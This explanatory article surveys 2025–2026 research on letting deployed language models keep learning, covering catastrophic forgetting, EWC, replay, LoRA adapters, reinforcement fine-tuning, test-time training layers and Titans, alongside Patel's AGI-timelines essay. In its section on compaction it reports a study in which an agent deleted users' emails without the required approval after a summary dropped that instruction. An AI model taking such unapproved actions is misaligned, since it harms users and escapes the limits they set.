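# Technical proposals of 2025 for language models that update their own weights after deployment

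## Why can a deployed language model not learn on the job, and why did that bear on AGI timelines?

Large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers spend months adjusting the weights, then freeze them and release the model. After that, the model retains nothing permanently from use. If a user spends an afternoon correcting it, it will make the same mistakes the next morning unless someone has kept a note of the corrections.

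Deployed language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to take in new knowledge or skills one after another without losing the old ones. During 2025 this became a leading argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is further off than many researchers at the AI companies expected. The term AGI has no settled meaning, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its thinking. In the same year, several research groups published methods for a model to keep updating its own weights while in use.

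### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a piece of text about four characters long. The training program compares this prediction with the token that really follows and computes an error, the loss, which is large when the network gave the true token a low probability. Calculus then supplies, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. A gradient step is one small adjustment of the weights in that direction:

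θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of directions, one per weight), and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times. They then train the model further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. Training an already trained model on new data is called fine-tuning.

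A company could keep applying the formula after release, even taking a gradient step after every conversation. But the loss measures error only on the data being trained on. If a developer fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, each step lowers its error on contracts without accounting for the effect on its French or arithmetic. Because the network spreads what it knows across shared weights, a step that helps with contracts can damage other abilities. The sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on something new is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer on the AI news site Transformer, mentions some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

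A popular way to limit the damage is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, as in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a large square table of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With thin tables 16 entries wide, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. An adapter for a whole model takes up about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Adapters suit small changes better than large new skills, and they have had mixed success at preventing forgetting.

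### Why developers freeze them at release

Forgetting is only one reason deployed models are frozen. Anthropic, which makes Claude, presents the freeze to its customers as a guarantee. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot, and an improved version ships under a new identifier. The systems around the model, such as safety classifiers and request-routing software, may change, and Anthropic warns that this can produce minor differences in behaviour. In an April 2024 comment reproduced by Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic described the model as a static file that tens of thousands of identical servers load. Sharing one set of weights among all customers also makes serving cheap, because a model that learned from each of them would need a separate set of changes for each.

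Updating a deployed model's weights also calls its test results into question. *In-Cell Learning (2026)*, a proposal for updating released models, argues that the main drawback of doing so is lost certification, not computing time. Between release and retirement, a model collects benchmark results, a red-team review (testers attack it to find weaknesses), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe a different model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos, in remarks that Transformer quotes, saying that earlier safety tests may no longer hold if a model keeps learning after deployment. Users could also damage a public model if every piece of their feedback changed its weights. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could erode its original training through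 the sheer number of updates.

Developers freeze a deployed model's weights partly by choice. Even if a new method solved forgetting, they would still have to test the updated model, guard against tampering and pay for the updates.

### What stands in for learning

When a language model's weights are fixed, its output depends only on its input. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes language models as functions with no memory between calls. They can still adapt during a conversation. If a user pastes in three examples of the style she wants, the model will usually write a fourth in that style. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its context window without changing its weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. The chat software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the examples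 stay in the window. When the session ends, the software stops sending them and the adaptation is lost.

Context windows have grown to a million tokens or more in several commercial models, but a long job still overflows them. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that Claude writes. Anthropic says compaction is also useful because the quality of responses degrades as a conversation grows.

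When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary can omit the user's instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for the user's approval before acting. In 100 sessions, it deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of such standing instructions. Most of the summarising models were fairly small, and the strongest kept anywhere from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the setting, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

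Stronger models handle compaction better, at least on benchmarks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks, such as replicating research papers and rebuilding command-line programs, and forced compaction at points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with million-token windows, the timing made no measurable difference to the score, though with only two runs of each configuration per task, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They attribute the result to the benchmarks' fixed goals and to the agent's ability to reopen files containing its unfinished work. In conversations with real users, which have no such backup, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone, the kind a new employee spends the first months learning, about six times as often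 as descriptions of what to build.

Retrieval is another substitute. Software looks up stored text that seems relevant to the request and puts it in the context window, leaving the weights unchanged. Chatbots that search the web or a company's documents work this way. Retrieval works well for facts that somebody has already written down. A model can also store notes about its own experience and use them later. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude create and edit files in a directory that persists across conversations. Transformer compares the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

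*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how far notes can help an agent on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, each attempted four times. The baseline agent could search some 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. The others wrote a short rule after each attempt, in the form "when this, then that", and could look up their rules later. With Mistral Large as the model, an agent told only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the baseline success rate, and one also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure reached 2.6 times. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company whose memory system the experiment used, and the design favors notes, because the tasks repeat and the correction for the first attempt is the answer to the second. Even so, of the 84 tasks the baseline never solved, the corrected agent solved 22 at least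 once in four attempts. It kept failing the other 62 with the right answer in its store or within reach. Faulty lookup or inconsistency in the simulated customer may explain some of these failures, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that good enough notes would make an agent competent.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sharply critical of all these substitutes. They score AI systems on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero on long-term memory storage, although the total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", strengths that cover for a missing ability, and warn that mistaking them for the real ability leads to bad estimates of when AGI will arrive. The scoring is open to dispute because giving the ten abilities equal weight is a convention. By then,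 people were already arguing publicly about this warning on timelines.

### Patel's essay of June 2025

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on 2 June 2025. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to make automatic transcripts more readable, pick clips to post, and draft essays passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these short tasks, which have text as both input and output, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. An editor he hires starts out mediocre and gets very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, whereas with a model he could only keep rewording the instructions.

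Patel compares a user who refines a prompt to a teacher who teaches the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel's teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next pupil, who has never touched a saxophone and has to play Charlie Parker from the notes. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

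Patel granted that models improve within a session. Four paragraphs into an essay, after he has rewritten their bad drafts, their suggestions become useful, but they lose that understanding when the session ends. He doubted that summaries would preserve it outside software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. Even there, he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the compacted summary had left out the reason for it. He also rejected fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones likelier, because his human editors had learned without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. Perhaps a smarter model could set its own exercises from a user's general comments, but he thought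 this sounded very hard and was unsure that it would work across different kinds of work. With models of the present type, he saw "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning", meaning learning that continues as data arrive.

On Patel's podcast, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even if progress in AI stopped, because companies could collect enough data on each task. Patel answered that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He argued that a model might manage many of the subtasks in a job, but that employees are valuable because they build up context, which a model does not do, so more data on separate tasks would not help. If he is right, rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence that AGI is near than they seem, because the tests measure what a model can do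 before it has any experience of the job.

He then gave dates on which he would take an even bet. He chose 2028 for an AI that does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He chose 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his channel and his preferences as well as a human hire would.

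Patel's dates are not those of a sceptic, and he stressed how uncertain he was. He also expected change to be more abrupt once models could learn on the job, because copies of a model working in thousands of different jobs could pool what each had learned. He thought such a system might become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms. He expected the companies to release a broken early version of continual learning before one that worked well. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the essay that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about online learning, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. Others, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that the lack of continual learning would hold models back as much as Patel thought.

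The essay's evidence is Patel's own experience with mid-2025 models on tasks he chose, and he says he is not an AI researcher. It shows that the substitutes failed for him, but not that they must fail. The claim that no obvious method existed is different, because a working method would refute it.

### Five tests for an answer

The five tests below for such a method are based on Patel's essay, but he does not set out these criteria himself. The first three closely follow his wording. The last two, on forgetting and cost, are inferred from his comparison with an employee, since he discusses neither.

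1. The learning persists after the session. A model that adapts to a document or a conversation and then resets has done what in-context learning already does, even if its weights moved in the meantime.
2. It works from ordinary feedback, without prepared data. Patel's editors learn from a remark or from watching a video do badly. If somebody must first assemble a training set or write a scoring program, the work of teaching has only changed its form.
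3. It covers skills and preferences as well as facts. Storing a new phone number is a much smaller thing than learning the saxophone, or learning what a particular client finds funny.
4. It leaves earlier abilities intact. An editor who learned the house style and forgot how to spell would not keep the job.
5. It is affordable for each user or job. What Patel wants to teach is particular to his channel, so the changes have to be particular too, and somebody has to compute, store and serve them.

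Commercially available methods do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Notes in a file persist, cost little and leave the weights unchanged, but they do badly on the third test, as the saxophone example showed. Fine-tuning with an adapter also persists and can change a model's style or habits, but it fails the second test because someone currently has to gather the examples, run the training and check the result.

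## Why did older methods against forgetting not settle the matter?

Training a neural network on all the data mixed together reliably teaches it many things without forgetting, because each gradient step accounts for the old abilities as well as the new one. Developers do this when they first train a large model, but they can't repeat it every time a user corrects a mistake. Long before 2025, researchers looked for ways to prevent forgetting with less computation. They penalised changes to the weights that mattered most, replayed a sample of the old data, or gave each new task its own parameters. All three approaches work on small networks.

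### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and his co-authors at DeepMind developed the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the fact that a large network can perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. Some setting that works for a new task B therefore probably lies close to the one the network found for an old task A. To keep the network nearby, they add a term to the loss:

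L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. F_i estimates weight i's importance to the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring with stiffness F_i.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, and the new task alone would move both to 2. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 2)², and the penalty for moving each weight is ½λF(θ − 1)², where F is the weight's importance and λ = 1. Each weight then settles at (2 + F)/(1 + F), where the pull of the new task balances the pull of the penalty. If the first weight has an importance of 9 and the second 0.25, the first stops at 1.1 and the second moves to 1.8, which accounts for most of the new learning. If both had an importance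 of 9, both would stop at 1.1 and the network would barely learn the new task.

To estimate F_i, the training program runs examples of the old task through the network and measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to a small change in weight i. Formally, F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i, which is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix also covers interactions between pairs of weights, but for a network with a billion weights it would have a billion times a billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

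Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, creating each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same new order. Ordinary training lost the old tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved them better but prevented the network from learning new ones, whereas EWC learned the new tasks and kept the old. They then trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn, giving it one point for each game it played at human level or better. With ordinary training, the agent never scored above 1 because it retained only one game at a time, while agents with EWC learned several. The Atari agents also had other help, including a few weights reserved for each game and a module that recognised which game was being played. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the digit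 results, though EWC learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

For language models, the importance estimates take a lot of computation and memory, because the training program has to compute extra gradients on old data and store the old value and importance of every trainable weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, say this overhead makes such methods hard to scale when training runs across many machines. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, needed 6.5 gigabytes per task for a model with nine billion weights, although they were training only an adapter.

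The estimates are also poor. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) traces one error to vanishing gradients. F_i is a squared gradient, and gradients shrink towards zero once a network handles its examples well, so EWC can underrate the weights that an old skill depends on. Ning and colleagues point to a different problem, that a single weight in a language model usually serves many unrelated concepts. Protecting the weights important to one task restricted the internal features used by other tasks 91 to 96 per cent as strongly as those of the protected task. A stronger penalty cannot fix this, because it also restricts new learning.

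How a model is pretrained also affects how much it forgets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested models of 20 to 150 million weights, pretrained with an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. When later trained on code, these models forgot 80 per cent less than conventionally pretrained models that had learned the code equally well, and adding EWC helped further. Changing the pretraining optimiser cannot help a model that has already finished pretraining.

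### Replaying old data

Replay keeps examples of earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. Gradient episodic memory, a stricter version, uses the stored examples to check updates. According to *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), it computes one gradient for the new data and another for each old task's examples. If a step along the new gradient would raise the loss on an old task, it substitutes the closest gradient that would not.

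Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grow in proportion to the number of tasks. A deployed assistant has the same problem, since everything it learns adds to what later updates must preserve. Updates can also damage the results of any stage of its original training, so a replay set that covers only general text leaves the later stages, such as safety training, unprotected. Outside the company that built the model, the pretraining data are usually unavailable, and old user conversations may be private.

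Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoid storing old training data by having the model generate its own replay data. Before each new task, they freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. They then train the working model on the new data while penalising any change in its predictions on the sampled text. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. When a model of two million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another, it lost each skill as it learned the next. With self-generated replay, it kept all four.

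Marek and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that starts a text, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as abstracts of medical trials and fairy tales. Penalising changes on these passages almost entirely removed the forgetting. However, they measured forgetting as average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether the model kept its polite tone, its refusals or its other behaviour as an assistant. Models learn that behaviour in the later stages of training, and the sampled passages do not resemble the data used there.

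### Adding parameters for each task

Researchers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. Before EWC, some trained a separate network for each game, and others enlarged a single network as new tasks arrived. Training cannot overwrite a skill stored in frozen weights, but the number of weights grows with every task, and the system needs a way to choose which ones to use for a given input.

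The LoRA adapter is a compact version of this idea. Freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the adapter changes the output of the layers it is attached to on every input, including inputs unrelated to the new task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on retention, against 0.617 for a model with an adapter 256 entries wide. After training on mathematics, the two were almost level, at 0.613 and 0.616. In exchange for better retention, the adapters learned less of the new material.

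Later results are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when they fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a general model of 205 million weights on mathematical text, and the adapter learned less and forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) recovered about four percentage points of the lost performance with a penalty like EWC's on the adapter's weights.

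Adapters also store little information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight. If that holds for adapter weights, the thin pair of tables described earlier, with about 131,000 numbers, could store at most about 65 kilobytes. Training one adapter on task after task would soon fill it. O-LoRA gives each task a new slice of adapter and keeps the slices orthogonal, so that none works in a direction another uses. But a table with 4,096 rows has room for only 128 such slices if each is 32 wide, and someone has to decide where one task stops and the next begins.

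### A test on language models

Ning and colleagues tested all three approaches on Google's Gemma-2 9B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, using the TRACE and MedCL benchmarks. TRACE has eight varied tasks, including code completion, summarising meetings and judging financial sentiment, with 5,000 training examples each. MedCL has ten biomedical tasks. The table gives the mean score over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the model had trained on the last one.

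| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Replay of 2% of old examples | 0.534 | not tested | not tested |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 0.542 | not tested | not tested |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

EWC helped a lot on TRACE with Gemma but made no clear difference in the other two settings. With Llama it reduced forgetting, and the model kept 97 per cent of its score on each task, against 92 per cent without protection. But it learned the tasks less well to begin with, so the final scores were close. On MedCL the researchers reused the penalty strength chosen on TRACE, and EWC might do better with its own tuning. O-LoRA did best in all three settings, but it adds parameters with every task.

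Ning and colleagues tested these methods against their own, which limits changes to a model's internal features instead of its weights. The version of their method that stored nothing from old tasks beat EWC only narrowly, and with Gemma on the TRACE tasks the difference was within the variation between training runs. The version that stored the model's internal states for 200 old sequences per task had the best MedCL result, 0.620. This version is a form of replay and takes about 1.4 gigabytes per task.

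The benchmarks are also easier than Patel's editing job. Each benchmark task has a clear beginning and end and thousands of prepared examples, while a real assistant would get a handful of remarks in no particular order.

### Do larger models forget less?

These weaknesses would matter less if larger models forgot less, but researchers disagree about whether they do. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several studies in which larger pretrained networks forgot less. In one of them, Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) suggested that larger networks keep their internal representations of different things further apart, so a change to one disturbs the others less. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), Ramasesh and colleagues found this benefit only in pretrained models, and networks trained from scratch on the tasks did not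 forget less as they grew.

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found the opposite, that forgetting got worse as models got larger. The researchers fine-tuned models of one to seven billion weights on a series of instruction-following tasks and tested domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension along the way. They suggest that larger models may forget more because they score higher at the start. For example, a model that falls from 70 to 50 on a test has forgotten more than a smaller one that falls from 45 to 40, but it still scores higher.

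*A Deafening Silence* (2026) has the most detailed measurements on the other side, using Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. Forgetting fell from as much as 3.1 nats (the unit of the loss) in the model with 160 million weights to 0.10 in the one with 12 billion. A rise of 3.1 nats means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen about 22-fold on average, while a rise of 0.10 means a fall of about a tenth. But the larger models had also seen far fewer new tokens per weight. When the researchers trained on more tokens, the larger models forgot too. The researchers call this forgetting "deferred rather than absent", which matters for a model that is supposed to keep learning for years.

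Marek and colleagues attribute the effect of model size to spare capacity. They pretrained two small models on English with a little Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish using replay. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and improved its Spanish without losing English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight and was nearly full, so it could learn Spanish only by losing English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. This is a problem for companies that want cheap assistants, because they save on serving costs by training small models on many tokens, in some cases up to 60,000 per weight.

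*CapTrack* (2026), which tracks many separate abilities through fine-tuning, found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting, although small models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Studies of model size conflict partly because they hold different things constant, such as the number of new tokens or the starting loss. Greater size can delay forgetting, but no one has shown that a larger model avoids it entirely.

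### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

In 2025 several groups reported that the training method made a large difference to forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards a fixed reference answer, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores on the model's own answers.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in a row. Final accuracy on each task was on average 10.4 points below its peak with supervised training and 2.3 points below with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy peaked at about 95 per cent with both methods but ended at 76.1 per cent with supervised training and 93.0 per cent with GRPO. On the general knowledge test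 MMLU-Pro, the supervised model fell from 47.5 to 30.6 per cent, while the GRPO model rose slightly to 48.3. In a smaller comparison on a three-billion-weight model, GRPO also caused less forgetting than supervised training with 25 per cent replay.

Lai and colleagues think GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised training because of how it calculates updates. It samples eight answers to a question and compares each score with the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. Supervised training changes the weights on every example, including those the model already handles and those far too hard for it. The same property of GRPO limits what the model learns. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the model scored 41.3 per cent after GRPO and 62.2 per cent after supervised training.

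In their main experiment, the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the reinforcement runs, which weakens the comparison because Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this by training dozens of models with each method under different settings and comparing the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting in experiments on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using language models with three billion weights. Supervised training gave much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, which is more evidence that size alone doesn't help.

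Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. This relation explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image experiment and 71 per cent in language models. A model trained on its own answers tends to stay close to its original behaviour, whereas training on reference answers from elsewhere can move it far away. The lower forgetting seen with reinforcement learning therefore seems to come more from the data than from the method itself. When the researchers trained an ordinary supervised model on answers written by a reinforcement-trained one, it forgot as little as the reinforcement-trained model. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with jigsaw puzzles.

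Luo and colleagues dispute how widely these results apply. They note that the datasets Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have been pretrained on similar material, making that material easier to retain. They built a new benchmark from five visual reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, including navigation, medical books and financial charts, and chose tasks on which the model initially performed badly. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting on this benchmark. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the new and old tasks are similar, because the model's behaviour on the old tasks is what has to stay fixed. They propose a method derived from EWC that records which weights moved most during each task and penalises moving them again, which avoids the compute-heavy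 importance estimates. They report less forgetting at three model sizes.

Even if reinforcement learning caused no forgetting, it would still need a way to score answers. The visual tasks came with correct answers that a program could check. But when Patel tells an editor that a clip is dull, his comment doesn't score the next eight attempts.

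## Can a model train on the text it is reading?

The methods in the last section assume a developer who trains a model on one prepared task after another. Test-time training instead updates the model with gradient steps on the incoming text while the model is in use. Nobody has to prepare data, because the text itself provides the training targets. Research groups published three influential designs of this kind between July 2024 and December 2025. They mainly wanted to process long texts with little computation, not to teach the model a job, and this affects what happens to the weight updates when the text ends.

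Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers turn each token into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. To process a new token, a layer compares its query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and mixes the values of those that match best. The layer stores every key and value, so it can recover small details, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks, an older design, keep only a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that they revise after each token. The work per token stays the same however long the text is, but everything they retain from the text has to fit in the hidden state.

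### Test-time training layers

Training already compresses an enormous amount of text into a fixed number of weights. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, used the same trick for the hidden state. They made it a small network inside the layer and revised it by gradient steps. For each token x_t, the layer works as follows:

1. It multiplies x_t by three learned tables to get a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t.
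2. The small network f, with weights W, tries to produce the value from the key. Its loss is the squared error, ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(k_t; W) − v_t‖².
3. The layer takes one gradient step, W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t).
4. It feeds the query to the updated network and passes the answer, f(q_t; W_t), to the rest of the model.

Before release, developers train the whole model on next-token prediction as usual. This outer training sets the three tables, the small network's starting weights W_0 and its learning rate, so that training the small network on keys and values helps the model predict text. Outer training requires gradients of gradients, because the layer's computation already includes a gradient step. After release, only the small network's weights W change.

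The smallest possible memory has a single weight, M, and returns M × k for a key k. Suppose M starts at 0 and a token arrives with key k = 1 and value v = 2. The squared error is (0 × 1 − 2)² = 4, and its gradient with respect to M is 2(Mk − v)k = −4. With a step size of 0.25, M becomes 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1. If the same pair arrives again, the error is 1, the gradient is −2, and M becomes 1.5. A query of 1 now returns 1.5, three-quarters of the target. Each repetition closes half of the remaining gap, so the memory changes most when its prediction is furthest off.

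The memory keeps no copy of the token. If a later token pairs the same key with the value 0, the gradient is 3 and M falls to 0.75, which erases half of what the layer had stored. Real layers have many more weights, so tokens with different keys interfere less, but they are still stored in the same weights.

Sun and colleagues built two versions, one where f is a single table of weights and one where it is a two-layer network. They trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights on 2.5 to 26 billion tokens and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a popular recurrent design. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On texts of 2,000 tokens the designs were about equal. At 8,000 tokens both versions of the new layer beat Mamba.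 On books of up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the new layers and the transformer continued to improve.

In an experiment with models of 125 million weights, Sun and colleagues first computed every gradient at the starting weights, which is easy to run in parallel. When they instead updated the weights after every 16 tokens, perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change they made. Updating after every token would lower perplexity slightly more but leave the chips idle much of the time.

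The single-table version trained about 10 per cent faster than the transformer on 2,000-token texts. The two-layer version made better use of long texts, but ran much more slowly than expected from its number of arithmetic operations. Sun and colleagues did not settle whether larger memories of this kind could ever be worth their running time.

### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google Research, develops the idea further. Its neural memory is also a small network and trains on the same kind of key-value loss, ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖², where M now stands for the whole network. The paper treats the gradient of this loss as a measure of surprise, since a token that the memory already predicts well produces a small gradient.

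If surprise alone drove the updates, the memory could miss whatever came just after a surprising moment, because the gradient may shrink to almost nothing once the memory has adjusted. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with a person's attention, which a startling event can hold for some time afterwards. They therefore added momentum, a running total of recent surprise, and a forgetting gate:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

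M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t is the change the memory makes at token t. η_t sets how much of the previous change carries over, θ_t sets the weight of the new surprise, and α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to erase. The model computes all three from the current token, using rules learned before release. It can set η_t near 0 when the subject changes, or α_t near 1 to clear the memory.

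In the single-weight example with η = 0.5, θ = 0.25 and α = 0.1, the first update still moves M from 0 to 1. In the second, the new surprise adds 0.5 as before, half of the previous change adds another 0.5, and the gate removes 0.1, a tenth of the stored value. M ends at 1.9 instead of 1.5. A third identical token would move M past the target, to about 2.26, so it matters that the model can lower η.

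Reading the memory changes nothing in it. The model feeds a query through the small network and takes the output. Behrouz and colleagues tried three ways of combining that output with attention. In the one that did best on long texts, which they call memory as a context, the model splits the text into segments and handles each one in four steps:

1. It turns the new segment into queries and reads the memory as the previous segment left it.
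2. It places what it retrieved in front of the segment's own tokens, together with a few fixed vectors that it learned before release.
3. Ordinary attention runs over the combined sequence and can use the retrieved material or ignore it.
4. The output of attention updates the memory, and the layer multiplies that output by a fresh reading from the updated memory.

In the first arrangement, attention comes before the update, so it can filter out tokens that are not worth storing. In the second, attention over a short window runs alongside the neural memory, and a learned gate combines them. In the third, the memory is a layer that processes the text before attention does. The fixed vectors that Behrouz and colleagues call "persistent memory" hold general knowledge about the task and never change in use, so they store nothing the model learns from a user.

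Behrouz and colleagues trained models of 170 to 400 million weights on 15 billion tokens and a model of 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens, and compared them with a transformer and several recurrent designs. At the largest size, the transformer had a perplexity of 25.2 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 48.6 per cent on language and reasoning tests. The side-by-side version of Titans reached 18.6 and 52.5 per cent. The best rival, which also combined attention with a recurrent layer, was much closer to Titans, at 19.9 and 51.4 per cent.

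The larger differences appeared in needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find a short string hidden in a long, irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the memory-as-context version found hidden pass keys 98 per cent of the time, numbers 97 per cent and words 95 per cent. The earlier test-time training layers scored 88, 4 and 0 per cent, and Mamba 2 scored 5, 0 and 0. The comparison did not include an ordinary transformer, which can find most such strings at that length.

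Behrouz and colleagues also tested Titans on BABILong, in which a model must combine facts scattered through very long documents. They report that Titans beat every model they compared it with, including GPT-4, and remained effective beyond two million tokens. However, they had fine-tuned their small model on the benchmark, whereas the large models, whose scores they took from the benchmark's creators, apparently had not been fine-tuned on it. The result shows that a small model can learn to do this kind of search over a very long text, but not that Titans would outperform GPT-4 at other work with long documents.

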